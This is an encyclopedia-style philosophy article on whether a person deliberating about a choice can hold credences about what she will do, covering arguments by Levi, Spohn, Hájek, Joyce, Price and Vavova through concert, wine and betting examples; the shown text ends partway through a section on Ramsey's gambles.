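# Credences about one's own future decisions and about the choice now being made

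## Credences, choices and the crowding-out thesis

In decision theory and the philosophy of action, the crowding-out thesis is the claim that a person deliberating about what to do cannot, or should not, have a degree of confidence about which option she will take. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to a concert. Her friends may think it 70 per cent likely that she will go, and she may have thought so herself this morning. According to the thesis, she cannot, or should not, assign any probability to her going while she is deliberating.

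The idea has Kantian roots. Kant held that we can view any action, our own or someone else's, at any time, both as a natural event with causes and as something a free agent does for reasons. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), describes a later, narrower view, in which the standpoint of freedom belongs mainly to the person who is now choosing, and only with regard to the actions she is choosing among. On this view, observers can predict what she will do, but she can't. This leaves open whether she relates to the choices she will make next week as an observer or as the agent.

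People conflate predicting and deciding because both can lead to the same view of the future. A player may expect to lose a match because her opponent is better, or she may decide to throw it. Either way, she thinks she will lose. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes the two by the reasons behind them. A prediction rests on evidence that the loss is likely, and anyone could ask whether any player will lose. When the player decides to lose, her reasons are whatever she sees in favour of losing, and only she can settle whether to lose.

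### Credence and its measurement

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks it will probably rain tomorrow might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. Her credence in a dry day should then be 0.3, because credences in possibilities of which exactly one is true should add up to 1.

Nobody can observe a credence directly, so theorists often measure it by bets. A person's fair betting rate for a proposition is the highest price she would pay for a bet on it, divided by what the bet pays if she wins. In Rabinowicz's example the bet pays 200 and she will pay up to 90, so her betting rate is 90/200, or 0.45. He assumes that 90 is also the lowest price at which she would sell the same bet. At that price she thinks neither side has an advantage, because a 0.45 chance of gaining 110 balances a 0.55 chance of losing 90. Many writers in this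 debate identify the credence with the betting rate, and some of the sharpest disagreements are about whether this is justified.

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worked out the modern theory in 1926, remarked that people who go to the station are in effect betting that a train will run. Say the trip is worth 10 to a traveller if the train runs and −5 if it doesn't, and her credence that it runs is 0.9. The expected utility of going is then

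0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5,

and she should go if staying at home is worth less than that. The weights in this sum are credences about the train. Her credence that she will go to the station does not appear in it.

Two further principles connect credences at different times. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2022), explains conditionalization, the standard rule for learning. When a person receives evidence E, she lowers her credence in every possibility that E excludes to 0 and scales up the rest until they add up to 1. Her new credence in X is then her old credence in X given E, P(X | E). For example, someone who gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of showing six raises that to 1/3 when she hears that the number is even.

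The other is the Reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. As Hájek states it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), a person's credence in X today should equal the credence in X that she expects, on average, to have later. If she thinks tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to leave her credence in rain at the weekend at 0.9 or at 0.5, it should be 0.7 now. The principle needs exceptions. A driver who expects to feel very sure of his driving after six drinks has no reason to be that sure beforehand, and Spohn (2023) treats it as well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions. Both principles matter here because, on the crowding-out thesis, a person may have a credence about her choice in the morning, none while she deliberates, and one again afterwards.

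### The weak thesis and the strong thesis

Rabinowicz distinguishes two claims that go under the same slogan. On the weak thesis, a person making a choice does not assign probability 0 or 1 to any of her options. The woman deciding about the concert may be 70 or even 99 per cent confident that she will go, but not 0 or 100 per cent. Other writers state the weak thesis in terms of certainty, belief or knowledge, and hold that she cannot know, or cannot be sure, what she will choose.

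On the strong thesis, she has a credence gap about her options, meaning that she assigns them no probabilities at all. The thesis excludes a credence of 0.5 just as it excludes 0.7, because both are definite credences with definite betting rates. Rabinowicz adds that the thesis concerns only unconditional probabilities. She may still have a view about how likely she is to go *if* her sister calls, and about how much she will enjoy the evening *if* she goes. However, she also has no unconditional credences in other events whose probability she thinks depends on which option she takes.

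Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" and defended the strong thesis for decades, thought that Rabinowicz had misstated the weak thesis. His reply, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007), makes two corrections. One, which Levi called a quibble, is that a person can assign probability 1 to a trivial prediction about her own choice. For example, if she is choosing among a concert, a film and an evening at home, she can be certain that she will do exactly one of the three.

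His other correction concerns the difference between probability 1 and certainty. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads converges to one half with probability 1, yet it remains possible that it does not. Likewise, an outcome can have probability 0 without being ruled out. Rabinowicz mentions a choice among infinitely many equally probable options, each of which would have to get probability 0. According to Levi, deliberation requires that the person rule out none of her options. Each must remain a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything she fully believes. Rabinowicz's weak thesis implies Levi's, but not the reverse, because an option with probability 0 can still be a serious possibility. The difference matters little for ordinary choices between two or three options.

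Levi also restated the strong thesis more exactly, keeping the substance of Rabinowicz's version. In his version, the woman assigns probability 1 to taking one of the three options and 0 to taking none of them, but she assigns no probability to any other proposition about which option she takes. So she has no credence that she will go to the concert, and no credence that she will go out, whether to the concert or to the film.

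Writers differ on how strict the prohibition is. Hájek takes the thesis to be that one cannot *rationally* have credences about what one will do while deliberating about what to do. Levi's 2007 claim is milder in one way, because he grants that a person could have such credences without contradicting herself. But he holds that they would be useless to her in deliberating and that she should not use them to calculate expected values. On Hájek's reading, Wolfgang Spohn and Itzhak Gilboa are mainly concerned with how a theorist should model a rational agent, and would leave these probabilities out of the model. Rabinowicz describes a still less strict version, in which the prediction is available to the person as a believer but she cannot use it as a chooser, and she can switch between the two roles at will.

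DCOP stands for Levi's slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek prefers "the DARC thesis", for "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", because the word "prediction" suggests a definite forecast. The strong thesis also covers credences that involve no such forecast. For example, a person who gives each of a million lottery tickets one chance in a million has a credence about every ticket but has not forecast a winner. Hájek calls a credence about one of the options now under deliberation an option-credence.

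### Defenders and critics

Spohn proposed the strong thesis in 1977. He thought hardly anyone would disagree, and the contrary assumption seemed absurd to him. He and Levi are its main defenders. Hájek also counts Gilboa, Huw Price and Jennie Louise among its advocates, though he notes that Louise sets out an argument for the thesis without quite endorsing it. The arguments mostly appeal to betting, the nature of agency, and the claim that option-credences play no role in a decision. The weak thesis has had more supporters, and for longer. Rabinowicz's list of its proponents begins with the economist G. L. S. Shackle in 1958 and includes Carl Ginet, David Pears, Alvin Goldman, Richard Jeffrey and Frederic Schick, as well as Levi.

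Rabinowicz, Hájek, James Joyce and Arif Ahmed reject the strong thesis. Joyce goes furthest, holding that an agent needs beliefs about her own acts to understand herself as their cause. Hieronymi rejects even the weak thesis, at least where it is a ban on certainty. She thinks one can be sure of taking a job and still have to decide whether to take it.

These writers may not all be disagreeing about the same thing. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) point out that Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, so that a half-formed intention to go to the concert already comes with a credence that one will go. Ramsey kept intentions and beliefs apart, and on his usage the same half-formed intention involves no credence at all. Liu and Price conclude that the dispute between Joyce and Levi is largely verbal. That conclusion may go too far, since Hájek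 and Rabinowicz have objections that do not depend on how one classifies intentions, but the warning about the word "credence" is fair.

### When the act happens and when the decision happens

The examples so far have been vague about the dates of the act and of the decision that settles it. These dates can be far apart, and the concert example can illustrate this.

In the simplest situation, the woman is standing at the box office this evening, deciding whether to go in. She deliberates, decides and acts within a few minutes. Her choice is under deliberation now, and everyone who accepts the thesis applies it to this case.

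Suppose instead that today is Monday and the concert is on Friday. Tickets are on sale at the door, and she plans to decide on Friday, when she knows how tired she is. This is a later choice, which she is not making today, but she may well have an opinion now about what she will do, and a friend who wants company may ask her for it.

Or suppose it is Monday and the concert is on Friday, but the box office closes tonight, so she must buy her ticket now or stay away. She is considering the same act on the same evening as before, so she is deciding today about a later act.

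Rabinowicz reports that most defenders of the thesis mean it to apply only to actions subject to the agent's current choice, not to those she will decide on later. It then covers walking in this evening and buying the ticket tonight, but not the Friday she has left open. Classifying the situations by the date of the act, rather than the date of the decision, would put the two Friday concerts together as future matters that one may predict.

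Deciding today about Friday raises the further question of whether she will turn up once she has the ticket. Joyce distinguishes deciding to do something from doing it, and treats an act as under the agent's control when she is sure that she would do it if and only if she decided to. If the woman is sure of that, her credence that she will decide to go equals her credence that she will go. If she isn't, she can ask how likely she is to go *given* that she buys the ticket, and might answer 0.9. That is a conditional credence, which the strong thesis does not rule out. Rabinowicz likewise says that proponents of the thesis in general take the choice to be unpredictable for the chooser, but accept that she can estimate whether she will carry it out. Levi is stricter, and counts an act as an option only if the agent is certain that she would perform it if she chose it. By that standard, a woman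 who doubts that she will turn up on Friday is choosing tonight whether to buy a ticket, and going is not yet one of her options.

Levi wrote in 1991 that, in a two-stage problem, the agent at the first stage may well assign probabilities to what she will choose at the second, and that she can take the same predictive attitude to her own future choices as to other people's. Ramsey had already allowed something similar in a footnote of 1929. Joyce, who opposes the thesis, also treats later choices differently from the present one. He holds that a deliberating agent may ignore the evidence about what she is likely to do, but not when the acts will result from future deliberations. In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) likewise understand proponents of the thesis to allow a deliberating agent credences about her actions at other times.

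The agreement is not complete. In 1978 Spohn seems to have entertained a wider thesis that also covered future actions. By 1999 he had given it up and held that, in a sequence of decisions, an agent can have probabilities for her future acts but not for her present ones. Schick, in contrast, applied the weak thesis in 2000 to options that a person only expects to face, because she can agonize about them beforehand. In the example of the Friday concert, she may lie awake on Monday night going over the reasons for and against going, without intending to decide until Friday. If the time of decision is what matters, this is a future choice, and she can say how likely she is to go. For Schick, she is already deliberating about the option, so she cannot be certain whether she will go.

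## Choosing a wine tonight, the case the thesis was made for

Hájek begins his case against the crowding-out thesis with a diner who will have either red or white wine tonight. On her way to the restaurant she may think it two-thirds likely that she will have the red, but the thesis rules out any such credence once she opens the wine list and starts weighing the two. The example suits the thesis well because the choice is hers, she will make it within minutes, and little can go wrong between ordering the wine and drinking it.

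Even so, she seems able to say which options are more likely. Hájek imagines a restaurant that also serves petrol. He thinks she would judge herself more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink petrol. The comparison with port shows little, because nobody can have red wine and port without having red wine, and she can see that without having a credence in either. The comparison with petrol is not much better, since a defender of the thesis can reply that she ruled petrol out before she began to deliberate. In Hájek's stronger example, someone has spent a long time choosing between jobs at two universities when one of the deans raises the salary by $10,000. She still hasn't decided, but it is natural for her to think that she is now more likely to take that job. Defenders of the thesis have to explain what is wrong with that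 judgement.

### Levi's vacuity argument

Principles of choice, such as maximizing expected utility, are meant to narrow down a person's options. In Levi's terms, they pick out the admissible options from the available ones. A principle need not exclude an option every time, but one that never excluded any would be vacuous. Levi argues that option-credences would make every principle of choice vacuous. For a diner who prefers the red wine to the white, his argument runs as follows.

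1. Assume that she has credences about which wine she will order, and that she uses them as she uses her other credences, to calculate expected values.
2. A rational chooser with such credences must be certain that she will choose an admissible option.
3. Red is the only admissible option. So she is certain that she will order red, and white is no longer a serious possibility for her.
4. According to Levi's weak thesis, every available option is a serious possibility. So white is not available.
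5. Red is now the only available option as well as the only admissible one, and the principle of choice has nothing left to exclude.

Adding a third wine doesn't change this. If red and white are equally good and the rosé is worse, she will be certain that she won't order the rosé, so only red and white will be available. Levi sees no contradiction in this, since a person can regard herself as having only one option, which most people would call having no choice. But he thinks that if this happened in every choice it would be "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", so he gives up the assumption that she has credences about which wine she will order.

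Levi derives the diner's certainty that she will choose rationally from the identification of credences with betting rates, and he wrote in 2007 that he had always meant the argument to depend on that identification. Hájek treats the certainty as a separate premise, so that one can judge the argument without settling how credences relate to bets. He thinks the premise is false. Whether a person is rational depends on what she is like, and her evidence about that will rarely remove all doubt. She may also be rational now but suspect that she won't be when the waiter comes. If the diner is 98 per cent sure that she will choose the better wine, she can have a credence of 0.02 in ordering the white, which is worse. White is then a serious possibility, and the principle of choice can still exclude it.

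In his next reply, Hájek supposes that she is fully confident in her own rationality. She is certain that she will order whichever wine is better, but until she works out which one that is, both remain serious possibilities. Levi could answer that an ideally rational person would see it at once. Hájek replies that such a person wouldn't deliberate at all, so the thesis wouldn't apply to them. This is probably his most damaging objection, because she is deliberating for exactly as long as she doesn't know which wine is better.

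He also objects to inferring from her certainty that she will order the red that the white is unavailable. She can still order the white by asking for it. Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* reports a related objection by David Hunt, who calls this kind of reasoning fatalistic because believing that one will do something is no reason to believe that one can do nothing else. Levi uses "available" in a different sense, which covers only serious possibilities. But in that sense, Hájek says, it is less clear that principles of choice would be useless, since the diner could still use them to confirm, after making up her mind, that red was the better wine.

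Baker still thinks Levi's idea is partly right, if it is restricted to certainty that doesn't come from deliberation. If the diner knew from a complete scan of her brain that she was going to order red, there would seem to be no point in weighing up the wines. But if she is certain because she has just concluded that red is better, her certainty is the result of weighing them up. That distinction may make a version of the weak thesis defensible. It doesn't support the strong thesis, since a diner with a credence of 0.7 in red isn't certain which wine she will order.

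Hájek also objects that options can tie. If red and white are equally good, both are admissible and both are available, but the diner still has a real choice. She may toss a fair coin, and then her credence in each should be 0.5. This objection is weaker than the other replies, because Levi only needs principles of choice to exclude something on some occasions, and he can agree that they exclude nothing in a tie. But it does show that his argument, even if it works, covers only choices in which one option is worse than another.

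Someone persuaded by these replies can still keep part of Levi's view. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, drops the ban on probabilities but keeps the requirement that each option be a serious possibility, because she thinks our ignorance of what we will decide helps explain why we seem free to decide either way. On her view, the diner can use evidence, such as how committed she feels to ordering red, to judge how likely she is to order it.

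Levi's argument would allow the diner to have a credence about the wine she will choose at a dinner next month. Suppose she is certain tonight that she will choose the better wine at that dinner and that it will be the red. White is then not a serious possibility for her, so a principle of choice would have nothing to exclude. That doesn't matter, because she isn't applying such a principle to next month's wines tonight.

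Levi does have to explain what happens when next month arrives and she has to give up the credence. Rabinowicz expects him to say that she "contracts" her beliefs so that she can choose. But she may still have the evidence for the credence and remember how she reasoned from it. Hájek adds that this is awkward for Levi in particular, who holds that the goals of an inquiry must justify a change of view, and it is hard to see which goal she would serve by forgetting that she usually orders red.

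### Spohn's argument that option-credences have no use

In 1977 Spohn gave a simpler reason for the thesis. To decide between the wines, the diner needs to know what she can expect from each and how much she would like it. She then takes the one she likes better, however likely she was to take it. Her option-credences make no difference to the choice, and nobody could infer them from her choices or preferences. Spohn concludes that there is no sense in attributing them to her. Levi agrees and calls such credences a "useless epiphenomenon".

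Brian Skyrms developed a model in 1990 in which a person's credences about the choice she is making are useful. As Hájek describes it, she starts deliberating with some credence in each of her options. She uses these credences to calculate the expected utility of each option and of the status quo, her present state of indecision. She then raises her credence in any option that does better than the status quo and repeats the calculation, until her credence in one option is practically 1 and she has decided.

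Suppose the red is worth 8 to the diner and the white 6, and she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. The status quo is then worth 7, the average of the two, and the red beats it by 1. A simple rule for revising her credences is to add that 1 to her credence in red and then scale both down so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.75 for red and 0.25 for white. The status quo is now worth 7.5, and repeating the rule raises her credence in red to 0.83, then to 0.875, and on towards 1.

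In this example Spohn could say that her credences merely record how far she has got in deciding. She could have compared 8 with 6 at the start and ordered the red. The case is different when an option's value depends on something correlated with her choice. Suppose a friend has already ordered food to match the wine he expects her to choose, lamb for red and fish for white. The kitchen has started cooking, so her order won't change the dish. She thinks he guesses right nine times in ten, whichever wine she chooses. The red is worth 10 to her with lamb and 2 with fish, and the white is worth 8 with fish and 2 with lamb.

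Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about, given how things already stand. To apply it, she needs to know how likely it is that lamb is coming, which depends on how likely she is to order red:

P(lamb) = 0.9 × P(red) + 0.1 × P(white).

If her credence in red is 0.5, her credence in lamb is also 0.5, and the red has an expected value of 6 and the white 5. If her credence in red is only 0.2, her credence in lamb is 0.26, and the red has an expected value of 4.08 and the white 6.44. On Skyrms's model, she will end up with the red if her initial credence in it is above about 0.41 and with the white if it is below that, so her option-credences now affect what she does.

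Evidential decision theory instead weights each outcome by its probability given that she takes the option. Given that she orders red, the probability of lamb is 0.9, so the red is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. By the same reasoning, the white is worth 7.4. Her credence in ordering red does not appear in either sum. Textbooks define P(lamb | red) as P(lamb and red) divided by P(red), which brings that credence back in, but Hájek and Rabinowicz think one can treat conditional probabilities as basic and leave out the division.

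So whether option-credences have a use in deciding depends on which decision theory is right. Levi would not accept the friend's dinner as an objection. He takes the crowding-out thesis to show that predicaments of this kind are not proper decision problems, and he objects to causal decision theory because it needs such credences. He also rejects Richard Jeffrey's original version of evidential decision theory, because it assigns a probability to every act, and keeps only theories that use the probabilities of outcomes given acts. His position is consistent, but it means that Spohn's argument will not persuade someone who already accepts causal decision theory. The same problem arises in game theory, where some central ideas, such as Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, assume that players have probabilities for their own moves. Levi treats that as a reason to re-examine those ideas.

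Even if Spohn is right that option-credences never help anyone decide, it doesn't follow that nobody has them. Hájek quotes Edward Elliott's argument that, in the standard theory, a person's choice doesn't depend on how much she would like events she can't influence, but she can surely say which of two such events she would prefer. Option-credences are also useful outside the decision they concern. Fernandes points out that people can make further plans based on what they will probably decide. The diner may tell a companion who has to order first that she is leaning towards the red.

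Spohn's argument has even less force against a credence about next month's dinner, because that credence can help her decide things now. If she is 90 per cent sure that she will want red, that is a reason to buy some while it is cheap. She would buy less if she were less sure, so the credence will show in her choices, and Spohn's point that nobody could find out what it is doesn't apply either. Rabinowicz makes the general point that a person facing a series of decisions may need to predict her later choices to know what to choose first.

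### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce also describes deliberation as a change in credences, but he gives these credences a different role. In his 2002 model, which Liu and Price quote at length, they are about what the diner will decide. While the wines seem equally good, she is equally confident of deciding on each. As the red comes to seem better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and she normally stops deliberating once she is certain of one or the other. Joyce thinks these credences are part of the explanation of how she comes to act, but he agrees with Spohn that they don't help justify her choice. He thinks it is always a fallacy to reason "I will probably order the red, so I should", and he doesn't use an act's probability to calculate its value.

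Joyce considers the objection that the diner's reasoning in this model looks like wishful thinking. The diner becomes surer that she will decide on the red only because she has noticed that it is better, without learning anything new about her own habits. Joyce answers that beliefs about one's own decisions are self-fulfilling under the right conditions.

Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, defines a self-fulfilling belief as one that is true because the person holds it. It isn't enough that the belief would be true if she held it, because that is also the case for someone who believes only what the evidence has established, whose beliefs depend on the facts. Whether a belief is self-fulfilling also depends on who holds it and when. A tennis player may win because she believes during the match that she will, even though the same belief a few hours earlier would have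 made no difference.

The idea that decisions are beliefs of this kind comes from David Velleman. Fernandes explains it with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is drawn to both. Velleman thinks that agents want, perhaps unconsciously, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it, and that this desire gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. This motive may tip the balance towards whichever option Tamsin comes to believe she will take. She would be right either way, and Velleman says that she therefore has "epistemic freedom", the freedom to assert any of several incompatible things without risk of being wrong. He compares her to a doctor who says where a nurse will take a patient. The nurse will go wherever the doctor says, so the doctor can contradict even conclusive evidence about what he is going to say and still be right.

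Joyce's 2002 version, which Jenann Ismael shares, is simpler. A belief that one will go to bed has to cause one to go to bed, but a belief that one decides to go to bed, if formed while deliberating, is already the decision. Fernandes reports that Joyce and Ismael both compare this to promising, because someone who says "I promise" thereby promises, whatever the evidence suggested about whether she would. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, Joyce (2007) says that an agent's beliefs about her immediately available acts are so closely tied to the causes of those acts that she can create evidence that outweighs the earlier correlations. A diner who has ordered red wine on most evenings can, by deciding on white, make herself certain that she will order it.

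This explains why such a belief is justified once she has it, but not why she is entitled to form it. Fernandes makes this objection, and argues that Velleman, Joyce and Ismael assume an unexplained ability to believe things at will. Antill raises a similar puzzle. Before the diner forms the belief, she knows that she would be right whether she believed she would choose the red or the white, so the aim of being right gives her no reason to prefer one belief to the other. She could prefer the belief about the red because the red would be better. Antill accepts this, and argues that when a belief is self-fulfilling, a reason to think that an outcome would be good can also be a reason to believe that it will happen.

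However, "the red would be better" is the sort of reason on which people normally base decisions. Joyce's model therefore gives Levi and Spohn less trouble than Skyrms's does. They can say that Joyce has described an ordinary decision and called it a belief, which is close to Liu and Price's view. Skyrms's model uses the option-credences to calculate what to do, so renaming them would not remove them.

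Neither Velleman's nor Joyce's account extends to next month's dinner. If the diner believes tonight that she will have white next month, that belief doesn't usually make it true, because she will look at the wine list again and choose then. She therefore has to go by the evidence rather than believe whatever she likes.

### Price on evidence and authority

In a 2007 paper that Hájek discusses, Huw Price argues that someone who is choosing has no evidence, from her own perspective, about what she will do. He is objecting to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had written that there is evidence about how people will act but that they should ignore it when they are acting. Ramsey's remark that "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency" inspired Price's view. If credences should reflect evidence and the diner has none about which wine she will order, it seems that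 she should have no credence about it.

Hájek answers that she has plenty of evidence. She knows what she has ordered in the past and what people like her tend to order, and anyone else at the table could use the same information to predict her choice. She can also feel a slight inclination towards the red, which Hájek calls a "tickle", before the others can see any sign of it. He adds that she could have a credence even without evidence. Someone who has to turn left or right in the middle of a maze might reasonably begin with a probability of ½ for each.

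In a later paper (2012), Price argues that the diner has a special authority about what she is going to do, which overrides any prediction and leaves a merely predictive claim unjustified. Hájek thinks this authority supports the opposite conclusion. If the diner knows more than the onlookers, they should be the ones without a credence.

Price can be read more charitably. Suppose the diner has ordered red on 14 of the last 20 occasions. For her companion, this is good evidence that she will order red again. For her, it is good evidence only if she is going to choose as she usually does, and she is still deciding whether to do that. The same is true of her slight inclination towards the red, which she can follow or overrule. On this reading, her authority is her ability to make either prediction false. Hájek instead takes it to be a further piece of evidence.

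That supports only a weaker claim than the strong thesis, namely that she need not let the record settle her choice. This weaker claim is what Joyce means when he says that a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do. The argument does not show that the record isn't evidence, or that she would be irrational to have a credence of 0.7 until she makes up her mind. Fernandes criticizes Price for conflating the idea that the diner is free to go against her evidence with the idea, as Price prefers to put it, that she has no beliefs about her choice at all. The first idea allows her evidence to be conclusive, but the second requires it to leave the question open.

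Hájek reports that by 2015 Price had moved to a milder position, on which the diner may have option-credences while she deliberates, but they are "muted" and don't guide her decision in the usual way. Hájek points out that a muted credence is still a credence, and asks what a muted credence is if credences are states that normally guide decisions.

Her record of 14 reds in 20 is evidence about next month's dinner for her just as it is for her companion, because she isn't deciding tonight whether to follow the pattern. A credence of 0.7 that she will choose red then seems right. The argument from authority doesn't apply to this credence either, unless she decides on next month's wine tonight.

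### Vavova's reply to Hájek

Jennie Louise sets out another argument for the thesis, and this one does apply to next month's dinner. To deliberate about the wine, the diner has to assume that she is an agent who can act on her reasons. But to predict which wine she will order, she seems to have to regard herself as an object moved by outside causes, and she can't coherently assume both. Hájek objects that if predicting a choice meant denying that the chooser is an agent, onlookers who predicted the diner's choice would be denying that she is one, and so would she when she predicted next month's order. Neither seems to deny it, so he sees no reason to think that she does when she predicts tonight's choice. Others commonly suggest that one can't take an agent's perspective and an observer's at the same time, just as one can't see an ambiguous drawing as a duck and a rabbit at once. Hájek is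 unimpressed by this too, because a person can have a credence without attending to it.

Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek dismisses the appeal to agency too quickly, and that wine is too easy an example to show its force, because once the diner has decided on the red, she only has to order it. The problem arises when a decision is hard to carry out. Vavova takes an example from Berislav Marušić, whose work she follows closely. Someone is thinking of running a marathon, which would take months of training, and she has kept about 30 per cent of her past exercise resolutions. Believing that she will stick to the training goes against the evidence, but if she believes that she probably won't, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. People who marry or give up smoking make similar resolutions. In another of Vavova's examples, a woman starting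 out in philosophy knows that women held only an estimated 16.6 per cent of full-time posts and that she is more likely than her male peers to leave. Vavova doesn't think such a student should have to choose between ignoring the figures and giving up.

She compares the marathon case with one in which the runner never breaks an exercise resolution but has a 30 per cent chance of a place, because the race admits runners by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. The runner should not treat them alike, because keeping up her training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she treats her training like the lottery, she is mistaken about what she controls, and the mistake may itself cause her to fail.

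Vavova agrees with Hájek that the bookmaker disregards the runner's agency, just as the runner would if she only predicted herself. But this does no harm in the bookmaker's case, because he is asking what will happen, while the runner is asking what to do. Vavova thinks the runner can also ask only what will happen and bet accordingly, but shouldn't do so while deliberating.

Vavova's final version of the thesis is that deliberation complicates prediction. The runner may have a credence about her success, and she needs one. For example, someone who ignores how often smokers fail to quit may try to quit alone and in a stressful month, which makes failure more likely. But the credence should have a different significance for the runner than it would if she weren't deliberating. Vavova can't yet say exactly what the difference is, but she sketches two possibilities. One is that the runner may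 be more than 30 per cent confident because the outcome is up to her, even though the objective chance is 30 per cent. This violates the Principal Principle, the rule that someone who knows the chance of something should have a credence equal to it. The other is that a record of past resolutions is weaker evidence than the odds of a lottery, so the runner should be less sure that 30 per cent is the right figure.

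Neither possibility would bring back the strong thesis, since the runner has a credence in both. Vavova has also changed the kind of prediction. The diner wonders which wine she will choose. The runner can choose today to enter the race, but she doubts whether she will still be training in two months, which depends on many later choices to get up early and go out in the rain. The marathon example shows that it can be a mistake to think about those later choices as one would think about a lottery, but not that the diner should have no credence about whether she will choose the red wine tonight.

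Vavova's version therefore covers choices further in the future than Levi's, Spohn's or Price's arguments do. In a note on predictions about one's future self, she says that anyone who only predicts what she will do disregards her own agency, and that whether this matters depends on what she is trying to find out. If the diner just wants to know which wine she is likely to have next month, a credence of 0.7 may be fine. But if she means to give up alcohol and is deliberating tonight about whether she will drink at next month's dinner, then on Vavova's view it would be a mistake to treat her past failures merely as evidence of how likely she is to drink, even though the choice is a month away.

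## Betting on one's own act, tonight and next month

We could try to measure how likely the diner thinks she is to order the red wine by offering her a bet on it. Such bets measure credences tolerably well for rain or horse races, but they are unreliable for a choice she is about to make, because she can decide whether the bet wins. Spohn and Levi each based an argument for the crowding-out thesis on this difficulty, which also appears in Ramsey's original model of betting.

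### Spohn on the size of the gain

Spohn (1977) observed in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* that the odds don't affect whether a person will bet on her own act. She will accept the bet if the gain is large enough to make that act the one she likes best, and otherwise she won't.

Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with figures that also fit the restaurant. Suppose the red is worth 8 to the diner and the white 4, in the same units as the bets. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she orders the white. If she buys it and orders the white, she gains 5 on the bet and ends up with 9, which is better than the red without a bet, so she buys it. Another bet on the white costs 4 and pays 6. The ratio of price to payout is still two-thirds, but the gain is only 2, so she turns it down. If that ratio measured her credence, she should treat the two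 bets alike.

She would also gladly sell the bet that costs 10 and pays 15, because she could keep the 10 and order the red, which she prefers anyway. A bet that she would either buy or sell counts as fair, so 0.67 is a fair betting rate for her ordering the white. But she would just as happily buy or sell a bet that costs 100 and pays 105, which makes 0.95 fair too. Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, describe this as having too many fair bets. If a credence is a betting rate, she has no credence that she will order the white, because she has no single betting rate for it.

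Rabinowicz objects that the diner must be certain she will order the white once she has bet on it, because if she has doubts, she may not want to risk 10 to gain 5. To be certain of this, she must be certain that she will choose rationally, and that certainty conflicts with the weak thesis once she can see which option is best. Spohn would then be defending the strong thesis by denying the weak one.

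Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that the diner only has to think it likely that she would order the white if she bet on it. While nobody is offering her a bet, she thinks she probably won't order it. When someone offers her the bet that pays 15, she thinks she will probably accept and then order the white. The offer has changed the credence it was supposed to measure. A betting rate is a disposition to accept offers, and it can't depend on whether anyone makes one.

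### Levi's collapse of betting rates to 1 and 0

Levi asks what the diner would pay for a bet that returns 10 if she orders the red, the wine she prefers. At a price of 9.99, she can buy the bet, order the red as she wanted to, and gain 0.01. The same reasoning works at every price below 10, so Levi puts the fair price at exactly 10, which makes her betting rate 1. He infers that if her betting rate is her credence, she must be absolutely certain of ordering the red.

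In Rabinowicz's version of the argument, the white gets a rate of 0 by subtraction. If the stakes are small, a direct bet on the white gives the same rate. A bet that pays 1 if she orders the white can't make up for the 4 she would lose by ordering it, so she would pay nothing for the bet. With larger stakes, the two methods give different rates. She would pay up to 6 for a bet on the white that pays 10, because any gain above 4 makes the white worth ordering. Her rates would then be 1 for the red and 0.6 for the white, which can't both be credences, since she will order only one of them. So the rates are 1 and 0 only when the stakes are small. Spohn himself says that bets with small stakes reveal credences, although his argument relies on gains large enough to change what she orders.

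Ties between options cause more trouble. Suppose the two wines are equally good, and someone offers the diner a bet that she will order the red or the same bet on the white, but not both. Rabinowicz points out that, by Levi's reasoning, she should be willing to pay the full stake for either bet and then order the matching wine. That would give her a credence of 1 in each. Levi agrees that this would be absurd, and replies that no rational person would pay the full stake for both bets. He thinks her indifference fixes only the rate for "red or white", at 1, and leaves the price of each separate bet open. But Rabinowicz had stipulated that she could buy only one of the bets, so this doesn't fully answer him. The case makes it harder to believe that the prices she would pay measure her confidence at all.

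Levi needs the collapse for his vacuity argument, in which the diner's certainty that she will order the red leaves her with only one option. Someone who finds that certainty implausible can instead conclude that the diner's betting rate of 1 is not her credence, since she may well doubt whether she will order the red.

### Ramsey's gambles

Liu and Price find the same difficulty in Ramsey's 1926 model. A gamble in this model gives a person one good if a proposition is true and another if it is false. If her preferences among such gambles are coherent, they determine both her credences and how much she values the goods. Ramsey's traveller, for instance, gambles on the train when she goes to the station, and on the figures given earlier the trip is worth 8.5 to her.

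To find out her credence that she will go, Ramsey would have to offer her a side bet on whether she accepts the first gamble. Suppose she gains 2 from the side bet if she goes and loses 1 if she stays at home. Liu and Price list her four options, and the last column adds the traveller's figures.

| What she does | Value in Liu and Price's model | Value for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Goes and takes the side bet | side bet's prize for going + expected utility of going | 10.5 |
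| Stays and takes the side bet | side bet's payment for staying | −1 |
| Goes and declines the side bet | expected utility of going | 8.5 |
| Stays and declines the side bet | status quo | 0 |

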